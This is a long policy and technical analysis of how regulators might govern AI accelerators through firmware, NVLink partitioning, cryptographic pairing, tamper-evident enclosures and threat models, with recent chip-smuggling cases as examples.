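Some server makers add a step to firmware delivery. Dell repackages Nvidia's board firmware and delivers it through its own management controller, according to its *PowerEdge* support page. Dell could therefore delay an update for customers who rely on its tools.

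Nvidia has no part in installing the firmware after it publishes the package. Its signature allows a board to accept new code, but Nvidia does not have the owner's BMC password and cannot make the owner restart a server. Nvidia can therefore block firmware by refusing to sign it, but cannot force an owner to install an update. An owner who does not want governance controls can keep the old firmware, which does not expire.

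Nvidia could probably put a strong control in the GPU itself without changing the hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors based on the open RISC-V design. Some of these power a system processor that can access everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. They suggest that modified firmware could stop the accelerator from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorizes it.

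Nvidia has some leverage over owners who are reluctant to install a control. On a DGX B300, operators have to update the GPU tray as a single unit, so Nvidia could bundle a control with fixes that owners want. This could also work for older machines. Nvidia's firmware guide for the DGX H100 and H200 lists version 26.07.2, which suggests that Nvidia was still releasing updates for them in July 2026.

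Nvidia could also use the host software to pressure owners to install the governed firmware. Fabric Manager won't start with an incompatible driver, and new AI software often needs a recent one. If Nvidia made new drivers require the governed firmware, owners who didn't install it would gradually lose access to new software. But a developer that only wanted to finish one forbidden training run could keep using its existing software for several months without much difficulty.

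### What the NVLink fabric can restrict

The NVLink switches can already limit which GPUs exchange data. An administrator divides the GPUs into partitions, and the switches carry traffic only within each one. Cloud companies use partitions to rent parts of a board or rack to different customers.

On an HGX board, Fabric Manager and its related programs configure the links and switches. For shared boards, Nvidia recommends running these programs in a separate virtual machine that customers cannot access. A customer can receive one, two, four or eight GPUs. In an NVL72, the administrator can create a partition from any set of GPUs in a few seconds.

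The administrator can define a partition in an NVL72 by the position of its GPUs or by the 64-bit number each GPU receives during manufacture. A regulator would prefer the numbers because, if the partition were defined by position, an owner could replace a compute tray and the new GPUs would automatically join the old partition.

A partition separates GPUs by giving each group a partition key. Nvidia adapted the software that manages the NVLink switches from InfiniBand, another of its network technologies, where a partition key is a label rather than an encryption key. If the keys work the same way on NVLink, the separation depends on whoever configures the switches, which in an unregulated rack is the owner.

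The next table distinguishes what Nvidia documents from what a regulator could build on it. The entire last column is inference.

| Function | Documented today | Possible governance use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate GPUs | Switches block traffic between partitions | Limit a job to four or eight GPUs on NVLink |
| Create a partition | Administrators do this with a command or a program | Switches accept only partitions that a regulator has signed |
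| Start without partitions | An NVL72 administrator can turn off the default partition of all GPUs | GPUs stay separate until a permit arrives |
| List GPUs | NMX-Controller reports each GPU's number, position and partition | The regulator compares the list with sales records |
| Check the switches | An audit tool reads the routes on A100 and H100 boards, but doesn't support B200 or B300 | Inspectors confirm that the routes match the permit |
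| Delete a partition | Administrators can do this at any time | A timer in the switch deletes it when the permit expires |

Nvidia would have to write new switch firmware for the signature check and the timer. Without the timer, an owner could keep an expired partition open by stopping Fabric Manager, the management software. On shared HGX boards, the switches keep forwarding traffic after Fabric Manager exits so that a software crash does not interrupt customers' jobs.

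Partitions would be most useful together with controls on the network cards. If a regulator divided an NVL72 into 18 partitions, one for each compute tray, traffic between trays would have to go through the network cards and their controls. A single tray would need about 40 years to reach the EU's threshold, compared with 2.2 years for a whole rack.

Partitions smaller than a tray would be less secure. In a GB200 tray, each pair of GPUs shares a host processor, and a feature called Extended GPU Memory lets both GPUs use part of that processor's memory without going through NVLink. Nvidia warns that this breaks isolation if the two GPUs are in different partitions, and recommends turning the feature off then. But the owner can turn it on and off through the tray's BMC, so a regulator should treat the tray as the smallest reliable unit.

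### GPUs without a configured fabric

A GPU may not run at all until its fabric is configured. On a server with eight H100s, jobs that use several GPUs fail to start if Fabric Manager is not running, according to DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* (Droplets are the cloud company's rented machines). The error message in its example reports that no GPU functions are available.

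But this results from how the software starts, and the GPU can work alone. Nvidia's guide includes a supported setup in which a virtual machine has one H100 or B200, no switches and no active NVLinks. DigitalOcean has customers turn off NVLink on its single-H100 machines, which then don't need Fabric Manager. The cloud company Ubicloud describes a similar setup with eight separate single-GPU machines on one HGX B200 board.

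Nvidia's guide describes a stricter rule for the GB200 rack. A GPU that joins the rack after the default partition has stopped accepting new members cannot run a workload until an administrator assigns it to a partition. Nvidia's driver may enforce this rule much as it does on HGX servers, in which case different software settings could let the GPU work alone. A regulator would have to test this before relying on an empty partition to disable GPUs.

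The GPUs could still exchange data more slowly, over PCIe on an HGX board or through the compute trays' network cards in an NVL72. The table compares theoretical one-way speeds, with 16 lanes of fifth-generation PCIe for each HGX GPU.

| GPU | Over NVLink | Without NVLink | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 on an HGX board | 450 GB/s | 64 GB/s over PCIe | 7 |
| B200 on an HGX board | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s over PCIe | 14 |
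| GB200 in an NVL72, between trays | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s through a network card | 18 |

The effect on a job is smaller than these ratios, because a GPU spends much of its time on arithmetic. For example, eight H100s could train a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers by splitting every layer among them. They would have to combine their results about four times per layer for each token, with 8,192 two-byte numbers each time. With a common method for combining them, each GPU sends 1.75 times the amount of data being combined:

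80 × 4 × 8,192 × 2 bytes × 1.75 ≈ 9.2 million bytes per token

This takes about 20 microseconds over NVLink and 143 over PCIe. At 40 percent of the H100's peak speed, the arithmetic takes another 133 microseconds. Losing NVLink would raise the total from 153 to 276 microseconds, so training would take about 1.8 times as long.

This estimate is rough because real PCIe transfers are slower than the theoretical limit, but the owner could do some of the arithmetic during the transfers or split the model in a way that requires less communication. A small model that fits on one GPU would lose much less. The GB200 would probably lose more than the H100, because it does arithmetic faster than the H100 and its network card is slower than the H100's PCIe connection.

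Turning off the fabric would therefore limit the server more than shut it down. Large jobs would run slower and cost more, but the owner could still run eight small jobs at full speed, one on each GPU.

### Boards, trays and cards in an owner's hands

If an owner moved an HGX board to another chassis, its NVLink switches, HMC and root-of-trust chips would move with it. A control in their signed firmware should therefore still work in the new server, unlike an agent on the old server's BMC. This inference from the layout of the parts does not apply to ordinary partition settings, which depend on software that the owner can install anew on the new host.

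The owner could also remove the GPU modules from the board, but would then need another compatible board whose firmware lacks the controls. HGX boards are specialized products, so a regulator could keep a register of them. At eight GPUs per board, a register covering 100,000 GPUs would list 12,500 boards.

In an NVL72, the switches are in separate trays, so a fabric control does not move with the GPUs. If the owner moved a compute tray to an unregulated rack, that rack's switches would determine which GPUs it could communicate with. The owner could instead replace the nine switch trays and leave the compute trays in place. For 100,000 GPUs, a regulator would have to track about 12,500 switch trays as well as 25,000 compute trays.

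GPUs sold as PCIe cards come without NVLink switches or a board controller. An owner can plug one into an ordinary server and later move it to another. The GPU's own signed firmware moves with the card, but a control that relies on NVLink switches would not work. Some four-GPU boards also lack switches. On the four-GPU HGX A100, for example, Nvidia connected the GPUs directly to each other.

The NVLink fabric does not limit the size of a cluster. Thousands of HGX boards can train one model together over their network cards, even if every board follows its partition rules.

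Nvidia's signing authority does not extend to other companies' accelerators. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips use their own firmware and chip-to-chip links. O'Gara and colleagues stress that controls have to adapt to such differences. A rule that applied only to Nvidia's equipment would also give developers a reason to switch suppliers.

Each of these companies could build a similar control, but it would not always be an independent check. Google and Amazon design accelerators and operate large numbers of them in their own data centers, where the company that signed the firmware would also be the regulated company. Huawei's cooperation would probably depend on the Chinese government, which might be a party to the same agreement.

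### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. US lawmakers had recently proposed requiring chips to verify their location, in order to prevent smuggling. US prosecutors later charged smuggling rings with trying to divert more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, according to TRT World. The Chinese regulator suspected that features like location verification could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denied.

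In a company blog post that August, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded that Nvidia's GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. He mainly argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He also argued that customers abroad would lose trust in American technology.

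Reber made an exception for tools that users choose to install, such as software for finding or erasing a lost phone. Nvidia's software for monitoring GPUs and estimating their location fits this exception because customers decide whether to install it. An optional control may help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a regulator who wants to stop a violation needs one that an unwilling owner cannot uninstall.

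Supporters of mandatory controls do not necessarily want secret ones. O'Gara and colleagues propose giving policymakers the option of licensing when the risks justify it or the owner is less trusted. They argue that reliable controls could reduce the need for broad export restrictions. If the United States could locate and deactivate smuggled chips, it might be more willing to let companies sell to countries that smugglers use as transit points. They also think a company such as Nvidia could use controls to enforce its terms of service, for instance against customers who build AI clusters from cheaper gaming GPUs.

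Nvidia could answer the secrecy objection fairly well by publishing the control's code and purpose. A hidden function could still exist elsewhere, as it could in open control modules that contain closed chips.

A single point of failure is harder to avoid. Nvidia's signing keys are already one, since anyone who stole them could sign malicious firmware, though the thief would still have to get it onto each server. Requiring regular permits would add another, because a failure of the central service that issues them could stop every machine, as it could with a BMC agent. A fabric control that let GPUs keep working individually after a permit expired would limit the damage, but it would also be weaker against a deliberate violation.

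Requiring several governments to approve each new rule, as in the flexHEG proposal, would make abuse less likely. But Nvidia would have to write the firmware that checks the governments' signatures, and could later sign a version without the check. The governments would need their own root of trust on the board to prevent this, and new firmware alone might not be able to provide one.

Political pressure on Nvidia would remain a problem even if the technology were secure. The US government could order the company to withhold permits from a foreign customer, and China could refuse to let its companies buy chips with such a control. A control held by Nvidia is therefore much better suited to US domestic regulation than to a US-China agreement.

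Chinese distrust could also reduce the number of chips the control covers. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would permit exports of the H200 to China, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. A mandatory control would give those authorities another reason to favor Huawei's accelerators, over which Nvidia has no power.

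## Whether an outside control can be tied to the accelerators it governs

A control in a switch tray, network card or management module governs an accelerator only while the two stay together. If the accelerator works without the control, the owner can move the accelerator to a server that lacks the control, or remove the control and leave the accelerator in place. The owner could also keep the control running with a few cheap accelerators as decoys while using the valuable ones elsewhere.

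Petrie and Aarne also point out that a smuggler can divert chips from the supply chain before anyone adds an outside control. A control on the die is already in place when the chip leaves the factory.

### Physical, cryptographic and functional ties

A physical tie uses a seal or casing, so separating the control from the accelerator leaves marks or damages the hardware. With a cryptographic tie, the accelerator checks for the control and stops working without it. A functional tie puts the control in a part that the accelerator needs to do useful work.

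Functional ties are the cheapest because they use parts the server already has, but they are weak if the owner can easily buy a substitute. Every accelerator needs electricity, but the owner can avoid a control in the power supply by installing any other suitable supply. A control in a network card is slightly better because large jobs depend on the card, but the owner can also buy ordinary cards without the control. NVLink switches are harder to replace, although GPUs can still work without them, at lower speed.

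High-bandwidth memory would tie a control to its accelerator much more securely. Petrie and Aarne note that this memory is difficult to manufacture and that all leading accelerators need it. Memory makers are trying to add processors to it, and a future version could carry a control. But the memory shares a package with the accelerator's die, so adding such a version to a finished accelerator is impractical.

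Physical ties can work on any accelerator without its maker's help, though they complicate cooling and repairs. Cryptographic ties leave the server open for maintenance but require code on the accelerator.

### A pairing protocol step by step

Existing standards already define many of the messages that a cryptographic tie would need. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), from the industry standards association DMTF, defines how one component in a computer can check another's identity and firmware. ISO/IEC published an international edition, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, in 2026. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022), a challenge first establishes the device's identity, a later request retrieves its measurements, and both sides can authenticate each other.

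Suppose a regulator has installed a control module in a server with four accelerators, and wants them to run only with that module. The pairing could work as follows:

1. Each accelerator has a private key from the factory and a certificate from its maker for the matching public key. The module has its own key, which the regulator has certified.
2. During installation, the module reads the four certificates. The regulator signs a list that pairs those accelerators with this module.
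3. At every start, the module sends each accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number together with hashes of its firmware, and the module checks the reply.
4. The accelerator sends the module a different random number. The module signs it and returns it with the pairing list. The accelerator checks the reply using the regulator's public key, which is in its firmware.
5. The module signs a permit that contains the accelerator's identity, a fresh random number from the accelerator and a running time of one hour. It renews the permit as long as the server follows the rules.
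6. If the hour ends without a new permit, the accelerator stops accepting work.

Current GPUs have what step 3 requires. Ansari describes identity keys that Nvidia fuses into the H100 during manufacture. A verification service from Intel (2026) can check H100 and B200 GPUs, singly or in groups, together with the host's trusted execution environment. The result covers much more than a serial number, since Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes checks on whether the certificate matches the GPU's report and whether the reference values for its driver and startup firmware have valid signatures.

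Existing parts could also replace the module. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that a BlueField-3 DPU signs its measurements with its own key. Nvidia also lists a root-of-trust chip that signs a hash of the BMC's firmware with a private key only this chip can access.

Steps 4 to 6 are the most difficult. Nvidia (2025) lists eight SPDM commands for its networking devices, all of which get information from the device or prepare to do so. None lets the device verify the identity of whatever is querying it. The SPDM standard supports mutual authentication, but Nvidia would have to implement it on the accelerator, add the permit, and make the accelerator refuse to run without it.

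### Identification without refusal

If the owner moves one of the four GPUs to an ordinary server, the GPU keeps its key and could still identify itself correctly, but the new server has no module to challenge it. The regulator's module can report that a GPU is missing, but the GPU computes as before. Revoking the GPU's certificate would not switch it off either. If a certificate is on hold, Nvidia's verification result only includes a warning for the verifier.

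Attestation lets an outsider identify the GPU that answered, but making an accelerator refuse to run without the outside control requires code on the accelerator, because no other component is certain to stay with it. A cryptographic tie that enforces the control therefore requires changing the accelerator's on-die firmware, even if the rest of the control is elsewhere in the server. The accelerator's maker would normally have to write and sign that firmware, which removes much of the independence that makes off-die controls attractive.

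The code on the accelerator could be short, since it only has to authenticate the module, check permits, count down and stop accepting work. The rules and measurements can stay in the module, where outsiders can audit them and a regulator can change them without new GPU firmware. According to a developer's outline on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU's system processor already signs measurements, so it would be a natural place for the permit check too.

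A local module also makes very short permits practical, because it could renew the accelerators' permits every hour and need its own permit from the regulator only once a month. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 2.9 days. If an owner removed every module, the accelerators could complete ten such runs before 30-day permits expired, but only about 1.4 percent of one run before one-hour permits did.

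Petrie and Aarne warn that if the chip's timer counts only active time, an owner could save up running time by leaving the chip idle. The firmware should therefore replace the old allowance at each renewal instead of adding to it.

A control could also slow accelerators instead of stopping them completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU falls to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. This would make a mistake less disruptive, but 100,000 H100s throttled this way would still reach the EU's threshold in about 290 days.

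Pairing also does not prove that the module and accelerator are in the same server. An owner could leave the module in one room and forward its messages to an accelerator in another, and every signature would remain valid. Timing can expose long distances. Ansari cites an estimate that using a network of trusted servers to locate chips by their response times could cost less than $1 million over several years. But 100 meters of extra cable adds only about a microsecond to a round trip, and normal variation in signing time could hide that delay.

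Forwarding would not help an owner much if the module only issued permits, since the module could still withhold them. But forwarding would be a serious problem for a network card that has to inspect traffic. To tie the traffic to the card, the accelerator would have to encrypt its data with a key shared only with that card. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic for confidential computing, though this adds some delay. Nvidia would have to determine whether new firmware could set up that encryption with a network card instead of the host.

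The parties also have to agree on who certifies the keys. Nvidia does not support other issuers' certificates on its external root-of-trust chips, so a foreign government would have to accept Nvidia's list of genuine devices. Guidance from the Open Compute Project describes letting the operator issue its own certificate instead. In the Caliptra design, the key for this certificate depends partly on a secret that the operator can add after delivery, so a thief who copied only the factory secret could not impersonate the device. A regulator could use this method for its own modules.

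Checking Nvidia's part of the protocol would be harder. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together from scattered sources how attestation works on H100-generation GPUs, because public specifications are lacking. A government that depended on the refusal code would need much better documentation.

### AMD's Platform Secure Boot as a precedent

Some server processors can already be restricted to certain machines. AMD's Platform Secure Boot can lock an EPYC processor to one server maker's firmware. AMD told ServeTheHome that processors leave the factory unlocked. The first time one starts on a motherboard with the feature enabled, it permanently sets fuses that bind it to the maker's signing key. After that, it works only on motherboards that use the same key. A security processor embedded in the AMD chip enforces the lock (IOActive, 2023).

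HPE instead puts the key in its own BMC chip. An HPE server still rejects unauthorized firmware, but the owner can move the processor to another maker's server, whereas AMD's method restricts where the processor can work. Like HPE's design, most off-die controls don't restrict this.

A regulator could ask accelerator makers for a similar lock, so that a GPU would start only with firmware signed by the regulator. The GPU could work in any server whose signed firmware included the control, just as a processor locked to Dell works in other Dell servers. That would make repairs easier than a list matching each GPU to a particular server.

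AMD's lock relies on fuses and a security processor that AMD designed into the chip. Installed GPUs may not have unused fuses that a firmware update could use to create a similar lock. Locking the host processor instead would not be enough, since the owner could move the GPUs to another host. AMD's lock also checks firmware only at startup, so a regulator would need separate permits to stop a server that was already running.

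The lock also has no effect until someone enables it. IOActive (2024) found that almost none of the systems it tested had the feature enabled. Its example is a consumer laptop, so the finding may not apply to servers, but a regulator would still have to check the fuses on every device. A smuggled processor that had never booted on a motherboard that locks processors would remain unlocked.

Platform Secure Boot has made processors harder to reuse. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* describes how recycling companies remove processors from old cloud servers and sell them for other machines. A locked processor may not work for the buyer, who cannot tell by looking that it is locked. ServeTheHome expects more electronic waste as a result. Dell acknowledged the trade-off but chose the extra security, considering reuse in other makers' servers a fairly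 limited need.

Repairs can fail for the same reason. Lenovo's *FQXSFPU4074G : Platform secure boot fuse is enabled but CPU 2 unfused* covers an error on two-processor servers. If a technician has replaced one processor with a new, unlocked one, Lenovo's first instruction is to put the original back. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that Lenovo confirmed using the lock in its servers, and the site's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* reports that Lenovo later brought it to desktops.

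For an AI accelerator, some loss of resale value would be intentional, because a smuggled GPU that works only with a regulator's firmware is worth little to the buyer. Legitimate resale and repair would need a dependable way to transfer the lock. A public register could record which accelerators are locked, since buyers could not tell by looking. A stolen signing key would be a greater danger, because permanent fuses might make the key impossible to replace.

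### Enclosures and disablement

An enclosure can tie an accelerator to its control without new code on the die. The simplest kind relies on numbered seals and video cameras, like those inspectors use for nuclear materials. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals could be defeated, but they think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators without detection. Seals need no battery, and data centers usually have cameras already.

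More advanced casings can detect a break themselves. Some have a winding conductor or conductive mesh in their walls, and its capacitance or resistance, which changes if someone drills through, is measured continually. Another method measures how radio waves behave inside the casing, though the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite was tested only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the owner unplugs the server.

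The casing can also supply the device's secret key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from small manufacturing differences, in this case in the electrical properties of the casing's mesh. The device measures the mesh whenever it needs the key. If someone cuts the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer derive the key, so a control removed from its casing cannot sign valid reports.

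This method doesn't need a battery, but deriving the key may take seconds. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining it with active sensors that respond within milliseconds. An attacker might also read the key from the circuits while the device is using it. Designers could prevent this by placing the wires where nobody can reach them without destroying the mesh.

Losing the key stops the reports but may not stop the accelerator. For the loss to stop the accelerator too, the key would have to protect something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware or the settings tuned for its circuits. That protection may be fragile, because an attacker with one readable copy of the firmware could use it on every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

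Petrie and Aarne therefore consider physical destruction as a response to tampering:

| Method | How it disables the accelerator | Can it be a retrofit? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | They discharge a damaging voltage into critical parts of the chip | Yes, without changing the die |
| Antifuses | High voltage permanently connects thousands or millions of tiny links in the chip | No |
| Nanothermite | A small electrical pulse ignites a reactive material on the chip's surface | Still experimental |

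Antifuses start out disconnected, and the chip has to be designed to work only if certain ones stay disconnected. An outside device cannot add antifuses, or the circuits that depend on them, to a finished die. Capacitors can damage ordinary circuits, which makes them the best option for retrofits, but they need stored energy. If the battery runs low during a long power cut, the enclosure has to destroy the accelerator while it still has power or leave it unprotected.

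False alarms would be expensive. If each enclosure held four accelerators and 0.1 percent of 25,000 enclosures had a false alarm each year, 100 accelerators would be destroyed annually. That would amount to about $4.7 million at the average cost per accelerator of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which includes the building and other equipment. The owner would also lose computing time while waiting for replacements.

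Heat is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of up to 1,200 watts per accelerator. If a protective layer covers the chip beneath its cooler, all that heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across the layer is:

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*)

Here *P* is the heat in watts, *d* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Suppose the layer covers 16 square centimeters, is 0.1 millimeters thick and has a conductivity of 1 watt per meter per degree, which is high for a plastic. The chip would then run 75°C hotter. A workable layer would have to be much thinner or conduct heat much better, while still containing a mesh that detects tampering.

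A larger enclosure can contain the cooler too, but the heat still has to get out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the casing and whose exact shape a radio sensor can check. For liquid cooling, tubes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to another loop outside. A tray producing 6.7 kilowatts of heat would need about 10 liters of water a minute if the water warmed by 10°C.

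Existing products show that strong enclosures are possible, but not that they are possible for chips as hot as AI accelerators. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four security devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken these four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

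### Maintenance against sealing

A sealed enclosure should stay closed, but AI hardware fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If all 466 were unexpected, hardware caused about 363 of them, or 0.15 per accelerator per year. The table applies this upper limit to enclosures of different sizes, assuming failures occur independently.

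| Accelerators in one enclosure | Hardware interruptions per year | Chance of a year without any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 4, as in a GB200 tray | 0.6 | 54% |
| 8, as on an HGX board | 1.2 | 29% |
| 72, as in an NVL72 rack | 11 | Under 0.01% |

A technician would probably have to open the enclosure less often, because a restart can fix some faults. Newer racks may also fail at a different rate from Meta's H100s. Petrie and Aarne call for more research on how often maintenance is needed and how far operators could reduce it.

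Small enclosures would need opening less often than large ones, and an attacker who broke into one would reach fewer accelerators. Tampering with an enclosure around a single chip might require equipment such as a focused ion beam machine. But small enclosures have to fit each accelerator design closely. Larger ones are quicker to deploy, especially if they match a standard tray or rack. Petrie and Aarne mention enclosing a whole data center as an extreme case.

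Spare accelerators could keep a large enclosure working without repairs. If one in ten hardware interruptions permanently disabled an accelerator, an NVL72 rack would lose about 5.5 accelerators over five years, and eight spares would be enough in roughly 89 percent of racks. But the owner could use only 64 of the 72 accelerators at first, so each would effectively cost 12.5 percent more. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators might accept a 5 percent increase to meet a regulation and 20 percent with strong political support. Spares are less useful in Google's TPU pods, where one failed accelerator can disrupt the routes between others. They also don't help when a pump or switch breaks.

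Supervised repairs look more practical for tamper-evident enclosures. At Meta's rate, 100,000 accelerators would have at most 42 hardware interruptions a day. If each required an inspector to watch a one-hour repair and apply a new seal, six inspectors working eight-hour shifts could handle the average day. An enclosure that destroys its contents would also need a secure way to disable that mechanism during repairs, and an attacker who could imitate the disabling command would not have to break the casing.

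Seals around trays and supervised repairs are the most realistic way to physically tie an outside control to accelerators already in use. They would make removal visible but would not prevent it.

### The seven cases compared

Without an enclosure or pairing firmware, only network cards and NVLink switches have a meaningful tie to the accelerators.

| Control | Existing tie to the accelerators | What removal costs the owner | Whether removal is visible |
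|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the BMC | None, because the BMC belongs to the motherboard | New BMC firmware, or another server for the accelerators | Reports stop, unless the owner has copied the signing key |
| Replaceable control module | None, although the server needs some module to start | An old module and a short shutdown | Reports stop, and the module may record that the cover was open |
| Power cap | None, unless the limit is in the accelerator's signed firmware | One command for a limit set on the host | Only through power readings or a check of the settings |
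| Network card or DPU | Functional, for jobs that span several racks | Ordinary cards and a short shutdown of each tray | Reports stop |
| Bandwidth limit between servers | None | Another network connection | Through inspections, or monitoring of every connection |
| Network tap or gateway | None | A cable around it | Hashes stop if all traffic moves, but a hidden extra link leaves no gap |
| Nvidia board or rack | Functional, through NVLink | Slower communication, or boards and switch trays without the control | Through inspections and a hardware register |

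## Which adversaries these controls would deter

Swapping out a control module takes about 15 minutes, whoever owns the server. A company that could lose its license over a broken seal has good reason to leave the module alone, but a smuggler who has already moved the server to another country has no such reason.

An owner who weighs costs and benefits will break a rule if:

*G* > *C* + *p* × *L*

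Whether these controls deter an owner from breaking a rule depends on the gain from breaking it, the cost of removing the control, the probability of getting caught and the loss that follows. Seals, taps and signed reports raise the probability of getting caught, so they deter only owners with a lot to lose. A control that disables the accelerator reduces the gain, so it can work even if the owner would lose nothing by getting caught.

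### Two threat models and five actors

Ansari divides adversaries into commercial actors, non-state actors and states. Ansari argues that compute controls should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspection does, rather than complete tamper-proofing. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence only for claims about past use, and also plan for dishonest chip makers and governments.

The two models differ most over states. For Ansari, a control succeeds if a state cannot remove it without being noticed. Petrie and Aarne would consider that insufficient if the other parties needed to know that the accelerators could not be misused tomorrow. The table therefore separates states that cheat secretly from states that break a rule openly. It also separates companies that rent servers from those that own them, because only owners can open the server case. The table's ratings are rough judgments.

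| Actor | Access | Skill | Scale | Fear of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | Software on rented servers | Low to very high | Whatever providers will rent out | Moderate, because the provider can close the account |
| Company under domestic law | Physical access and administrator rights | High | Up to hundreds of thousands of accelerators | High |
| Smuggling network | Physical access from delivery onward | High in logistics, probably modest in chip engineering | A handful to 10,000 accelerators per shipment | High until the goods arrive, then low |
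| State cheating secretly | Physical access, laboratories and power over domestic suppliers | Very high | Whatever it can hide | High |
| State breaking a rule openly | The same | Very high | Its whole stock | None |

### Cloud tenants

All seven controls could hold against a tenant if the cloud company runs them and wants them to work. The tenant cannot replace a module or run a cable around a tap. Amazon's Nitro cards already withstand customers who rent a whole machine, and Nvidia's software for dividing NVLink can run where customers have no access to it. The cloud company would still have to close the internal channel from the host to the BMC, and it could not rely on a power limit that a tenant with administrator rights can reset.

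Identifying the tenant is harder. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese AI developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of the seven controls identifies the customer behind an account. A tenant could also rent from several providers, none of which would have a record of the whole cluster. If a provider knowingly helps a forbidden customer, the regulator faces an adversary with physical access to the hardware.

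### Companies under domestic law

A large AI company has the engineers to defeat most of these controls, but it would need many people to do so. Replacing the network cards for 1,024 accelerators would take 16 technicians a working day, and any of them might report the work. Regulators can also demand documents and question staff.

If the penalty for a secret training run is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 50 percent, a company would expect to gain only if the run were worth more than $500 million plus the cost of removing the controls. Even a modest chance of detection can therefore deter a company if the penalty is large and the government is willing to impose it.

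Control modules, governed network cards, taps and signed NVLink settings should all work against such a company if inspectors visit occasionally. A BMC agent could also work if the owner cannot copy its signing key. Even the easily falsified traffic monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested has some value, because a company that falsified its readings would have to involve its own staff in a fraud. A power limit on the host is the weakest of the seven. Changing it leaves no lasting trace, so a regulator would need a separate meter.

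### How a restricted rack reached Shanghai

Smugglers typically buy accelerators legally through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and says that shipments range from a few GPUs to 10,000.

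On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center had a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which are subject to US restrictions on China. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the system, matched the numbers to a late 2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and said it did not know how these had reached Shanghai.

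The equipment included a GB300 NVL72 rack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier claimed that the rack would be difficult to smuggle because of its size and weight, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said its racks had gone to Malaysia under an export license, and that Chinese records describe a GB300 rack as security for a $14 million loan.

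Journalists reading financial records made the discovery about a year after the shipment. The manufacturer had the serial numbers all along, but apparently nobody had checked whether the rack was still in Malaysia.

Checking in person isn't always enough either. In a March 2026 indictment, US prosecutors described an intermediary that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks and that the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, an inspector who only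 counted servers and read their labels could have approved a warehouse full of replicas.

### Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, the day Gigabyte announced its findings, Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Earlier that month, it had begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners to use the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

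Fleet Intelligence is host software, so it runs on the part of the server that the owner controls most easily. Published descriptions suggest that it works as follows:

1. The operator installs an open-source program, or agent, on each server.
2. The agent reads data such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It cannot change how the GPU works.
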